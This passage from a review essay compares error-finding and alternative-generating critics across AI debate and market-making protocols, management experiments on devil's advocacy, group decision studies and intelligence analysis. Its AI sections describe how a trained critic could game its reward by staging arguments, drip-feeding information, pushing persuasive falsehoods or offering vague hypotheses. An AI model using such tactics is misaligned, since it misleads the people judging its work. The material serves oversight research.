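With N = 50 and n = 10, the top version's chance rises from 2 percent to 18 percent. Arcadia could strengthen the proposer without changing the critic, or the reverse, by changing n for one role at a time.

On programming problems, selecting a proposer only for pleasing the judge made it win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary prompted critic reversed the drop. Also selecting the critic's best critiques made essentially no further difference on programs, puzzles or formal proofs. The test covered 28 questions, and its sampling error was too large to rule out a small benefit.

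Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite after preliminary runs in which an untrained critic did no better than no critic. Both results may be right, because a proposer that picks the best of ten solutions has little chance to learn what a fixed critic misses, whereas one that trains for thousands of steps can learn this and use it on every problem. Arcadia acknowledges that its method cannot show such learning across questions. If this explanation is correct, a fixed critic is adequate for checking finished work, but a critic whose verdicts are used to train the proposer has to keep learning alongside it.

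### Rewards for a new hypothesis

None of these reward schemes credits a critic for proposing a hypothesis that nobody had considered. A developer could reward a hypothesis when somebody confirms it, when it changes the judge's mind, or simply because it is new.

*MADA-RL* (2026) comes close to the first option. Several models answer a question, and a critic reads their answers and gives its own. The main term of its training signal is

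2 × (R − g),

where R is 1 if the critic's answer is correct and 0 if not, and g is the share of the earlier answers that were correct. If all of them were wrong, a correct critic earns 2, and it can only have done so with an answer that nobody had given. If three quarters were right, it earns 0.5 for a correct answer and loses 1.5 for a wrong one. The critic can still collect the 0.5 by copying, so the reward favours new answers most strongly where they are most needed.

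The method needs known correct answers during training. In an outage, causes are confirmed late, and only if somebody investigates them. A critic can therefore earn reward by naming causes that are easy to confirm, or by being vague, since "a configuration problem" is true of many outages. It can also list every cause it can think of, which a penalty for each suggestion would discourage. If a correct diagnosis saves five hours and a check takes ten minutes, the penalty should be one thirtieth of the reward for a correct diagnosis. On average, the critic then gains by suggesting a cause with a 5 percent chance of being right and loses by suggesting one with a 2 percent chance.

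The second option appears in *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020). One model predicts what a person will believe about a question after hearing all the arguments. A second model writes an argument and is rewarded according to how far the person's new belief is from that prediction. This second model resembles a trader who buys shares in a prediction market and then publishes news that changes their price. The first model revises its prediction after seeing the argument, and the two repeat the process until the prediction settles.

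This reward suits an alternative-generating critic because it rewards only what the prediction had not anticipated. In the outage example, the objection about midnight raised the engineer's confidence in the leak from 0.625 to 0.77, and naming the certificate then lowered it to 0.20. Based on the size of each change, the reward would be about 0.15 for the objection and 0.57 for the certificate. On open questions, the first model predicts a probability for every possible answer, so a critic can also be rewarded for introducing an answer with a very low predicted probability. Hubinger argues that debate tests only the two most convincing positions, whereas this process should continue until every convincing position has been heard.

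A critic that maximizes its total reward can game the reward scheme. It might first argue for the leak, raising the engineer's confidence from 0.77 to 0.90, and then name the certificate. Its total reward would be 0.13 + 0.70 = 0.83, instead of the 0.57 it would get for naming the certificate immediately. Hubinger warns that a critic could similarly release information in small pieces, and he proposes training it to consider only the current step. A critic can also be rewarded for a persuasive falsehood, because falsehoods change beliefs too. Hubinger hopes that later arguments will expose falsehoods and the predictor will learn to ignore them, but someone has to find those arguments.

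A commenter on the proposal pointed out another weakness. Suppose the task is to add up a million numbers, and each argument may mention only two numbers and their sum. In a debate, the judge only has to see which of two claims is better, and the opponent can locate an error in about 20 steps by repeated halving, as in the prime-counting example. In market making, the person has to reach the right total from the arguments alone, which takes about a million steps.

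In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried market making with language models in both roles, using prompts and no training. The models revised their estimates up to ten times on questions about facts, ethics and common sense. Average accuracy on the five tests rose by 6 to 10 points from the first answers for the Qwen models. For the GPT models, the change ranged from −1.0 to +2.7 points, and gpt-oss-120B became less accurate on four of the five tests. Some of the improvement may come from having more chances to think. Every question had two possible answers, so no critic could introduce a third. They also did not test the method with critics that try to deceive.

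The third option, a bonus for novelty, is the easiest to game. If the critic receives 0.2 for any cause missing from the engineer's list, it can earn that bonus by blaming cosmic rays. If a program measures novelty by comparing embeddings, the critic may only need unusual wording, as with Schaeffer and colleagues' poet prompt. Novelty works better as a condition for reward, so that a confirmed hypothesis earns nothing if it was already on the list.

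Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues test such schemes before training by comparing the scores an agent gets for arguing for a true answer and for a false one. If the judge believes the truthful agent with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A developer could prompt a critic to propose the true cause of a past outage in some runs and a plausible false one in others, then compare the rewards. A difference near zero would mean the critic has little reason to prefer the truth. The test depends on how well today's models can imitate a dishonest critic.

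### Credit for a wrong suggestion

A wrong hypothesis may still have been worth checking. Suppose an expired certificate caused 30 percent of similar past outages, and the engineer can read the expiry date in seconds. Suggesting that the engineer check the certificate is good advice even if the certificate turns out to be valid. A critic rewarded for confirmed causes gets nothing in that case, or a negative reward if there is a penalty for each suggestion.

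Over enough cases, a suggestion that is right 30 percent of the time is also rewarded 30 percent of the time, but this can take many cases. If a kind of suggestion is right once in 20 times, there is a 36 percent chance that 20 such suggestions all fail, and a critic trained on those 20 cases will learn to stop making them. Reinforcement learning magnifies the effect, because a model that stops making a suggestion also stops receiving evidence about it. Objections are less affected, because the judge can often confirm a fault in the answer immediately.

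One way to reduce the noise is to base the reward on how similar suggestions have turned out, instead of on the result in the case at hand. Suggesting the certificate would then earn 0.3 each time, minus the amount deducted for the check. But unusual hypotheses, which people are most likely to overlook, have no such record. Another way is to ask the judge whether the suggestion was worth checking given what was known at the time. The judge can answer at once and without hindsight, but this rewards the critic for sounding plausible, which brings back the problem of persuasion.

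A suggestion can also help indirectly. In Hirt and colleagues' basketball experiment, some students who explained a win by one rival team went on to rank another rival higher. If an engineer reads a wrong suggestion about a nightly backup and then thinks of the certificate herself, a reward for confirmed hypotheses gives the critic no credit. Rewarding the critic for changing her belief might give it that credit, provided the developer measures her belief after she has had time to think.

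### What the opponent does in provable protocols

Theorists have designed debates in which honest answers provably win. They started from a weakness in the original proposal, the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A fast test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them quickly. Her opponent, Bob, knows that one of her claims about the ranges is false but can't say which, so he loses.

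*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. If one of 100 subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 1 percent chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice chooses is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.01, and she gets almost no reward for hiding the flaw.

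Alice's payment in each round is

ρ^(−k) × a × (z − p).

Here p is Bob's probability for the current claim, and z is 1 if the claim holds when the truth values of its subclaims are drawn at random from Bob's probabilities, and 0 otherwise. The number a is 1 if Alice says that p is too low, −1 if she says it is too high and 0 if she accepts it. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's. The round number k counts down to 0, where human judgement determines z. If ρ is greater than 1, the rewards grow as k falls, so an honest Alice who loses early rounds to a lying Bob can recover all her losses at the end.

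The number ρ measures how fragile an argument is. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose a claim about a drug holds if most published studies support it, and two thirds of them do. Overturning the majority takes errors in a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4. An argument that fails if any of its 100 steps is wrong has a ρ of 100. Bob can defeat a fragile argument by giving low probabilities, even when the argument is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for safety. The first version of their paper defined fragility in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 version corrects the error.

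Proofs about ideal play do not guarantee that training will find it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model as prover and estimator on questions about long stories. The models exploited each other's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges. Guan and Hou think a larger model alone would not fix this, but this one may have been too weak to break an argument into sensible parts.

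A later protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), simplifies Bob's task further. Alice lists her subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how fragile the argument is, and if the result exceeds an agreed threshold ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice's original claim is false, each round has at least a 1/ρ chance of selecting another false claim, so d rounds catch her with probability at least ρ^(−d).

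Suppose every claim rests on 99 studies, ρ is 4 and the debate goes three levels deep. One debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so about 290 debates are enough to catch it with 99 percent probability. Checking everything would take 99³, or about 970,000, human judgements. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable than in the earlier protocol, where Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

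Neither protocol requires Bob, the opponent, to supply a new hypothesis. He produces only probabilities in the first, and does a calculation and makes a random choice in the second. He does not have to know which subclaim is false. In the original debate, he had to identify the flawed part himself and could also reply with a better answer.

Alice therefore has to supply everything the judge will consider, which limits how useful these proofs are for diagnosis. To show that a memory leak is the best explanation, she could list 99 other causes and claim that none of them fits the evidence better. This argument fails if any of the 99 claims is false, so its ρ is 99 and Bob can get it rejected. She would also have to claim that her list is complete, and at the last step of the debate a person would have to judge whether any cause is missing. The protocols can stop Alice from winning with such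 an argument, but they give Bob no reason to mention the certificate.

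## Devil's advocates and counter-proposals in human groups

Management researchers have compared objections with rival proposals since the late 1960s, mostly by having people make plans for a company. In devil's advocacy, someone criticises a plan without offering another one. In dialectical inquiry, someone proposes a full counter-plan based on opposite assumptions. These are the nearest human equivalents of an error-finding critic and an alternative-generating critic, respectively.

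Suppose managers want to cut prices because they assume customers are leaving over cost. A devil's advocate might point out that sales also fell in regions where the company is already the cheapest. Someone offering a counter-plan would instead assume customers are leaving over quality, and would propose spending the same money on a better product.

### The two procedures

Dialectical inquiry entered management research with Mason's *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969). Mason wanted a planning method that would expose the assumptions behind a plan, so that managers could reconsider them, and suggest better ones. Criticism can expose assumptions, but suggesting better ones requires an alternative.

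He tried his method at a company called RMK Abrasives. Simko (1992), in *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*, describes how the top executives had split into two camps with almost opposite views of how to run the business. A deadline left no time to test whose assumptions were right. Mason proceeded in four steps:

1. He set out one camp's plan and the assumptions behind it.
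2. He did the same for the other camp's plan, which served as the counter-plan.
3. In a structured debate, he went through ordinary operating data, such as profit and return on investment, and showed that every item could support either plan.
4. The executives, who had watched the debate, drew up a new plan.

The executives disagreed about assumptions, though they had thought they were arguing about the data. By Bayes' rule, a figure that is equally likely under both plans' assumptions should not move anyone towards either plan.

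*Assumptional Analysis* (1979) turned this approach into a general procedure for uncovering, analysing and challenging assumptions. In the version Simko describes, a group lists the assumptions behind its strategy, negates them, and asks whether the data would then support a different strategy. Negating assumptions is a simple way to generate alternatives. For example, someone who blames an outage on a memory leak assumes that the fault built up gradually. Negating that assumption suggests a sudden cause, such as an expired certificate.

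Tung and Quaddus (2001), in *Conflict Management in Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus-Based Decision Making Approaches*, used typical classroom versions of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. In devil's advocacy, half of each group left the room while the other half wrote down assumptions and recommendations, then returned to criticise all of them. The writers revised their work until the critics were satisfied or time ran out, and the whole group voted. In dialectical inquiry, both halves wrote assumptions and recommendations, with one half's assumptions directly opposing the other's. They debated the two sets and then voted on the combined list.

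Cosier (1981) argued that the fundamental difference between devil's advocacy and counter-proposals is whether the critic has to specify an alternative course of action. He suggested that a group might get the benefits of examining its assumptions without an alternative. If so, writing a counter-plan takes more work than is needed to find errors.

Ellerman (2025), in *Devil's Advocacy Within Organisations*, gives a reason to develop an alternative anyway. Economists judge a choice by its opportunity cost, the value of the best option given up. A plan with no visible flaw can therefore still be the wrong choice, and its sponsors have little incentive to work out how else the money could be used. Ellerman counts this search for alternatives as part of devil's advocacy. Intelligence agencies also use the term for building a case for a rival explanation, but the management experiments use it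 only for criticism.

Ellerman's argument requires the best alternative, but dialectical inquiry supplies an opposite one. If customers are leaving because deliveries are late, a debate between cutting prices and improving the product leaves out the right answer, which is to deliver on time.

### Experiments with prepared reports

Many early experiments replaced the debate with written reports. In a 1978 experiment that Simko recounts, Cosier and two colleagues had 108 business undergraduates run an imaginary shop that sold two products. The students set prices, product mix, advertising and promotions over eight rounds. After the second round, some received an expert's plan alone, some the plan with a critique, some the plan with a counter-plan, and some nothing. Students who received the critique earned more than those who received the counter-plan or the plan alone in all three simulated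 markets, and more than the unaided students in two of them.

Cosier and a colleague later mailed a case to planners at the charity United Way. Judges consistently gave low ratings to the plans written by people who had received a counter-plan, and found those plans too cautious. But the planners worked alone, and neither experiment included the debate that Mason had considered essential. In another of Cosier's experiments, from 1980, the two methods did not differ overall.

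Schwenk ran a more informative test in 1982. He gave business undergraduates a plan, either alone or with a critique, a counter-plan or both.

| | Without a critique | With a critique |
|---|---|---|
| Without a counter-plan | Worse | Better |
| With a counter-plan | Worse | Better |

Both conditions with a critique beat both conditions without one, so in this experiment the objection made the difference. The design separates the effect of an objection from the effect of a rival answer, which experiments on AI debate have not done.

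Supporters of dialectical inquiry replied that their method had always included criticism, so Schwenk had only reinvented it under another name. If they are right, the poor results in these experiments apply to a rival plan presented without any argument against the original, not to Mason's full procedure. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order in which people received the material affected the results, and concluded that earlier experiments might not have set up either method properly.

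### Experiments with working groups

Later researchers let groups write their own plans and criticisms. In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of MBA students analyse a business case by devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus (open discussion until everyone agrees). Management academics rated the results. According to Simko, both structured methods produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry was also better than devil's advocacy at bringing out assumptions, its original purpose.

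*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison over several sessions with fast-rising middle managers. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again beat consensus, but this time they did not differ from each other. So the advantage over consensus does not depend on using students.

However, the managers who used structured disagreement accepted their group's decision less readily than those in consensus groups, and in the 1986 experiment the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together. As the managers gained experience with the methods, their reactions became more favourable and they made better decisions in less time.

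Both methods also helped groups do better than their members could alone. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with that of its best member. Groups using either method made significantly better recommendations than their best member did, and dialectical inquiry groups also produced better assumptions. Consensus groups showed no such gain.

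The remaining comparisons between the two methods conflict. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result, but those groups took longer. Under devil's advocacy, groups of people who tend to think about problems along few dimensions wrote worse recommendations than the other groups did, and a few members dominated the discussion.

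*Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) also found an advantage for criticism. Groups that used devil's advocacy considered more solutions to a business case and chose a better one than groups that used dialectical inquiry or an expert's plan.

These experiments all use plans for imaginary companies, which are never carried out, so experts can rate how sensible a plan looks but not whether it would have worked. A group that has just answered a list of objections will probably write a plan that is easier to defend, and raters may reward this even if the plan is no better. The same risk arises when AI judges rate an explanation by how plausible it sounds.

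Business games partly avoid the problem because a computer calculates the results. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers ran companies in a simulation called the Executive Game. Dialectical inquiry left the companies in a better long-term position than either devil's advocacy or consensus did, and the participants liked it more. Simko ran the same kind of simulation with undergraduates, MBA students and managers, and dialectical inquiry again outperformed consensus. But in Cosier's shop, which was also a business game, the critique did better than the counter-plan, perhaps because the participants read a counter-plan that somebody else had written.

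Schwenk tried to settle the dispute by combining the experiments statistically. *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (Schwenk, 1989) reached different conclusions from an earlier narrative review of the same studies. In a second meta-analysis a year later, he found that devil's advocacy beat a plain expert report. Dialectical inquiry did not reliably do so on ill-structured tasks, where people disagree about what the problem is. Yet neither method beat the other.

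Those results are compatible. Suppose criticism raises ratings by 6 points with a margin of error of 4, and counter-plans raise them by 3 with the same margin. Only the gain from criticism is clearly above zero, but the 3-point difference between the methods has a margin of almost 6. The meta-analysis is therefore stronger evidence for using criticism than for preferring it to counter-plans.

Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and found that case and field studies inside companies supported dialectical inquiry, which uses counter-plans, while experiments favoured devil's advocacy. The field studies are weaker evidence because they did not compare the two methods directly. But they had practising managers, leaders with real authority and, at RMK Abrasives, two plans that people already believed in, all of which the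 experiments lacked.

### Why a counter-plan might narrow the search

Valacich and Schwenk found that groups given a counter-plan considered fewer possibilities than groups given only criticism. This is surprising, because a group with a counter-plan starts with two possibilities. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

A second plan may make people overlook other options. Cosier and Schwenk suggested something similar in 1980, after an experiment in which 96 students predicted a company's price-earnings ratio from three financial figures. They thought that two contradictory plans encourage people to pick one, whereas a critique leads them to return to the data and form their own assumptions.

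*Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (Schwenk, 1984) partly tests this explanation. Participants suggested strategies for a company after reading or watching an expert's report, a report with a critique, or a report with a counter-plan. A control group received no help. People who read a critique proposed more strategic alternatives than people who read a counter-plan or the report alone. This result fits the explanation, but it could also occur if criticism widened the search and the counter-plan had no effect.

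Two further results count against the explanation. Schwenk counted narrower proposals, for single functional areas of the company. People given the written critique, the videotaped counter-plan or the videotaped report made fewer of these than the control group, so criticism does not widen every kind of search. He also measured how far the expert's report influenced people's final recommendations. If people had been choosing between two plans, some should have moved to the counter-plan, weakening the report's influence. The critique did weaken that influence, but the counter-plan did not.

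Many participants may have dismissed the counter-plan, as the baseball followers in Hirt and Markman's study seem to have dismissed a win by the Florida Marlins. A counter-plan made by reversing assumptions may seem equally far-fetched to readers. A critic that looks for the most probable overlooked answer would not have this weakness.

Another explanation is that counter-plans take attention away from the original plan. Tung and Quaddus asked 172 students in 37 groups how much they had disagreed about the task itself. On a budgeting exercise, the average disagreement score was 36.9 with devil's advocacy, 32.8 with dialectical inquiry and 32.9 with consensus. On a planning exercise, the scores were 36.7, 32.8 and 31.4. They think one-way criticism led to more focused scrutiny. However, they treated the students' answers as independent, even though students in the same group shared a discussion.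 Only nine groups used devil's advocacy and eight used dialectical inquiry, so the difference is less certain than it appears from their statistics. They also did not measure the quality of the decisions. Three earlier experiments with similar software did, and found no significant difference between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry.

People who write a whole plan may also become attached to it and defend it instead of looking further. If so, dialectical inquiry should cause more personal conflict than devil's advocacy, but Tung and Quaddus found almost no difference. On the budgeting exercise, personal conflict averaged 11.3 with dialectical inquiry and 11.8 with devil's advocacy. The students typed their comments anonymously, though, which may have reduced conflict.

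The best-supported explanation, from Schwenk's 1982 experiment, is that counter-plans did badly when nobody criticised the original plan. It is still unclear whether a counter-plan also narrows the search for alternatives. To find out, a researcher would have to compare how many alternatives people propose after a critique alone and after the same critique with a counter-plan. Schwenk's experiment included both conditions but did not count alternatives, and the experiments that counted alternatives had no condition that combined a critique with a counter-plan.

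### Sincere and assigned dissent

In most of these experiments, the critics had no view of their own. The researchers told them to object or gave them the opposite assumptions. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has studied whether it matters if critics believe what they argue.

An extract from her book, published in Spirituality & Health as *how to make the best decisions* (2018), describes one experiment. Each participant considered a legal compensation case and saw preprogrammed arguments that seemed to come from other people. Two of these people agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In some sessions a third, B, argued for high compensation. The researchers told participants either that this was B's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases. Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts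 about the case, and the researchers counted how many were the participants' own and how many came from others.

This design holds the content of the criticism constant, so any difference must come from what people believe about the critic. In an early comparison of this kind, devil's advocates mainly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held, while sincere dissenters prompted them to think more broadly.

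Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. They compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. The last result is the most surprising, because people knew that this advocate believed the assigned position. Apparently, being given the role was enough to make the dissent less stimulating.

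In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that real disagreement stimulates other people's thinking and that it is hard to argue with someone who is only pretending. Ellerman worries that once a company appoints an official devil's advocate, other employees may decide that criticism is no longer their job. Similarly, one AI judge in Elasky and colleagues' experiments did far less of its own checking once it had a critic.

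Almost every AI critic is an assigned devil's advocate. Its prompt tells it to look for flaws, or its training rewards it when the judge rejects the answer, and a judge who knows this may discount what it writes. A developer could reduce the problem by letting the critic agree with the proposer and rewarding it for correct verdicts, so that its disagreement is evidence of an error. Nobody has tested whether people would then respond to it as they do to a sincere colleague. Nemeth's experiments also measured how widely people thought, which matters most when the judge has to find a missing answer. If the critic instead points to a specific flaw, such as an expired certificate, an engineer can check the claim whether or not the critic is sincere.

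Sincerity may also help explain why counter-plans did well in companies. Mason presented both plans himself at RMK Abrasives, but each had executives who believed in it. In the laboratory, researchers usually invented the counter-plan or assigned it to people at random.

### Groups whose members hold different information

The experiments on business plans cannot show whether dissent leads a group to the truth. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave groups of three students a task with a correct answer, which was to choose an airline pilot from four candidates.

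Each candidate had ten attributes. The best one, C, had seven good points and three bad ones, while A, B and D each had four good and six bad. Each student saw only six attributes per candidate. For A, B and D, these were all four good points and two of the bad ones. For C, they were all three bad points and three of the good ones. In a pretest, 87 percent of people with the full information chose C, compared with 11 percent of those with a partial set. The group could identify C only by pooling what its members knew.

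After the students stated their preferences, the experimenters formed groups with different patterns of disagreement. Groups in another condition received the full information from the start.

| Preferences before the discussion | Groups | Chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All for the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Divided, with nobody for C | 46 | 26% |
| Divided, with one member for C | 42 | 62% |
| Full information for everyone | 19 | 100% |

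The second row shows that a wrong alternative can help a group find the right one. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71 percent of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54 percent for groups that agreed. One group whose members agreed exchanged no information and just stated their preferences and chose their shared favourite. The benefit of a wrong alternative is the less certain result, because it only just reached statistical significance. A well-known 1985 experiment found no benefit from disagreement when nobody preferred the right answer, although Schulz-Hardt and colleagues consider their own test sounder.

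Having a member who favoured the right candidate, C, helped much more. Groups with such a member mentioned 77 percent of the information about C, compared with 58 percent in groups that disagreed without one and 46 percent in groups that agreed. Whether two or three candidates had support made no difference to the success rate. This suggests that, for an alternative-generating critic, including the right answer among the alternatives matters more than how many alternatives it offers.

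These figures allow a rough estimate of how much such a critic might help. Suppose it proposes the right answer in 44 percent of cases and a wrong one in the rest, and influences people as a sincere colleague would. A group that initially agrees on a wrong answer would then succeed in 0.44 × 62 + 0.56 × 26 = 42 percent of cases, instead of 7 percent. The estimate leaves out the harm an alternative can do when the group is already right, because the experiment had no groups with partial information that initially agreed on C.

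It also assumes that the critic can supply facts that the judge lacks. Disagreement helped these groups because it made people mention things that only they knew, and the dissenters' advantage disappeared once the analysis accounted for how much each group had talked about C. In the AI experiments, too, a second adviser helped most when the judge could not read the story. A critic that has read server logs the engineer has not seen is like a student with private information about the pilots. If the critic and the engineer have only the same report, the critic can help only by thinking of a cause that she has missed.

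## Intelligence analysis and military red teams

An intelligence analyst who has to say who carried out an attack, or whether a government is hiding a weapons programme, may have little evidence and may never learn the right answer. Intelligence agencies therefore teach structured analytic techniques, which are written procedures for raising objections to a judgement and considering rival explanations. US agencies greatly increased their use of these techniques after misjudging Iraq's weapons programmes before the 2003 invasion, according to *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce.

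An intelligence question such as who carried out an attack has a true answer, so researchers can test whether a technique helps people find it. Management researchers, by contrast, mostly had to ask experts whether a plan looked sensible.

### Diagnostic, contrarian and imaginative techniques

The best-known catalogue, the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), describes 12 techniques in three groups. Diagnostic techniques make the assumptions and reasoning behind a judgement explicit. Contrarian techniques challenge the current view, and imaginative techniques generate new perspectives and scenarios. The table shows which group five of the techniques belong to and how each might apply to the web service that failed at midnight.

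| Technique | Group | What the analyst does | Applied to the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Assumptions Check | Diagnostic | Lists the assumptions behind a judgement and asks whether each one holds | Asks whether the fault really built up gradually |
| Devil's Advocacy | Contrarian | Builds the best case for a different explanation | Argues that the certificate expired |
| Team A/Team B | Contrarian | Joins one of two teams that develop competing views | One team argues for the leak, the other for the certificate |
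| What If? Analysis | Contrarian | Assumes that an event has happened and explains how it could have come about | Supposes that the service fails again after the leak is fixed |
| Red Team Analysis | Imaginative | Thinks through the situation as an adversary would | Asks how an attacker would have brought the service down |

The three groups do not match the division between finding errors and generating alternatives. A Key Assumptions Check mostly finds errors, but all three contrarian techniques in the table require someone to develop an alternative. Unlike the one in management research, the CIA's devil's advocate argues for a different explanation. That makes the role closer to dialectical inquiry, so the experiments in which criticism worked better than counter-plans do not support the CIA's version.

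Artner and colleagues reviewed intelligence papers that show how some of these techniques work in practice. One CIA paper examined four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each assumption, the analysts weighed the evidence for and against it, noted gaps in the information, asked what would follow if it were wrong, and looked for signs that it had once been true but no longer was. The last check is useful to engineers too, since a service that has always failed because of memory leaks can start failing for another reason.

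A "what if" paper from the National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the US intelligence agencies as a group, started from the assumption that a harmful event had occurred and described what could have caused it. The Council deliberately gave no probability for the event. Leaving out the probability makes it easier to develop an unlikely possibility in detail, but the reader has to judge how seriously to take it.

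Another CIA paper used Team A/Team B to explore a country's political future. Artner and colleagues thought the paper should have stated whether the two teams really disagreed or had only been assigned their positions. One reason this matters is that people in Nemeth's experiments thought more broadly when they believed a dissenter was sincere.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a companion to the CIA's catalogue, separates finding errors from generating alternatives more clearly, with one chapter on checking evidence and another on generating hypotheses. Analysts first check the source, the information and its relevance, then generate explanations, and then review those explanations systematically. The same analyst can do all of this, so the two jobs happen at different times but not necessarily by different people.

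The agency also tells analysts to check the source and the information separately, and not to connect the two judgments until both checks are finished, because a reliable source may pass on a third-hand rumour and an unreliable one may have seen something important. An AI critic could similarly assess a log entry before it is given the explanation that the entry is supposed to support.

The wording of a question can exclude the right answer before anyone examines the evidence. The Defense Intelligence Agency gives the example "Where is the WMD in Iraq?", which assumes that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. It recommends asking "why?" about the question, then about each answer, partly because this suggests other possible answers. Similarly, an engineer who asks where the memory leak is has already excluded the certificate as the cause.

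### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, or ACH, combines both jobs in one procedure. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a favoured explanation and discount evidence against it. The core of the method has four steps:

1. List every plausible hypothesis.
2. List the evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and rate how well each item fits each hypothesis.
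4. Add up only the ratings that count against each hypothesis, and keep the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

Analysts also remove evidence that doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses, check whether the conclusion depends on one or two doubtful items, and list future events that would support or undermine it.

Suppose an engineer considers a memory leak, a traffic spike and a full disk as hypotheses. She gives an item of evidence −2 if it strongly contradicts a hypothesis, −1 if it somewhat contradicts it, and 0 if it fits or has no bearing.

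| Evidence | Memory leak | Traffic spike | Full disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures began at exactly midnight | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Memory use was high | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visitor numbers were normal | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| The disk was half empty | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | −1 | −3 | −2 |

The midnight timing doesn't count against a full disk, because a nightly backup could have filled it. High memory use contradicts none of the three explanations, so it doesn't affect the totals. The engineer keeps the leak as the explanation because it has the least evidence against it.

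If somebody suggests an expired certificate, that hypothesis gets 0 in every row and ranks first. Nothing in the original matrix shows that a better explanation is missing. Only the first step of ACH generates alternatives. ACH tells analysts to make the list complete, but *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) points out that it is unclear how they should select the hypotheses. The fault-tree experiment suggests that a warning about missing hypotheses would not be enough.

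The scoring rule can also favor vague hypotheses. A hypothesis such as "a configuration problem" contradicts almost no evidence, so it can score better than a specific one that is more useful and more likely to be right. Because the rule ignores supporting evidence, it can rank an improbable hypothesis first even when all the ratings are reasonable.

Suppose four items of evidence each have a probability of 0.9 under hypothesis A and 0.3 under hypothesis B. A fifth has a probability of 0.1 under A and 0.3 under B. If A and B were equally probable at the start, Bayes' rule gives odds of

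(0.9 / 0.3)⁴ × (0.1 / 0.3) = 81 × 1/3 = 27 to 1

in favour of A. An analyst using ACH might mark the fifth item as strong evidence against A and find nothing that clearly contradicts B. She would then choose B. The rule also takes no account of how common each cause was before anyone looked at the evidence.

### Tests of the matrix

Early experiments gave ACH limited support. Artner and colleagues describe two controlled experiments, published in 2000, with analysts at US military intelligence centres. Structured hypothesis testing made the analysts markedly more accurate in one experiment but had little effect in the other.

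*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) used a more complicated problem, the 1989 explosion that destroyed a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa. The 24 participants were given three possible causes (a crewman ramming the powder bags too hard, a spark from friction, and deliberate sabotage) and 60 items of evidence in four rounds. Half filled in an ACH matrix as they read, and the others read without one and rated the evidence at the end.

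The experiment measured bias by comparing how confident people were in a hypothesis with how favourably they rated the next round of evidence for it. It could not measure accuracy, because nobody has established the cause of the explosion. In an earlier report on the experiment, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) found that among people with no experience of intelligence analysis, the correlation between confidence and evidence ratings was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among those with experience, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, which was not a significant difference. Each of these four groups had only five to seven people, so even the large effect among beginners needs to be replicated.

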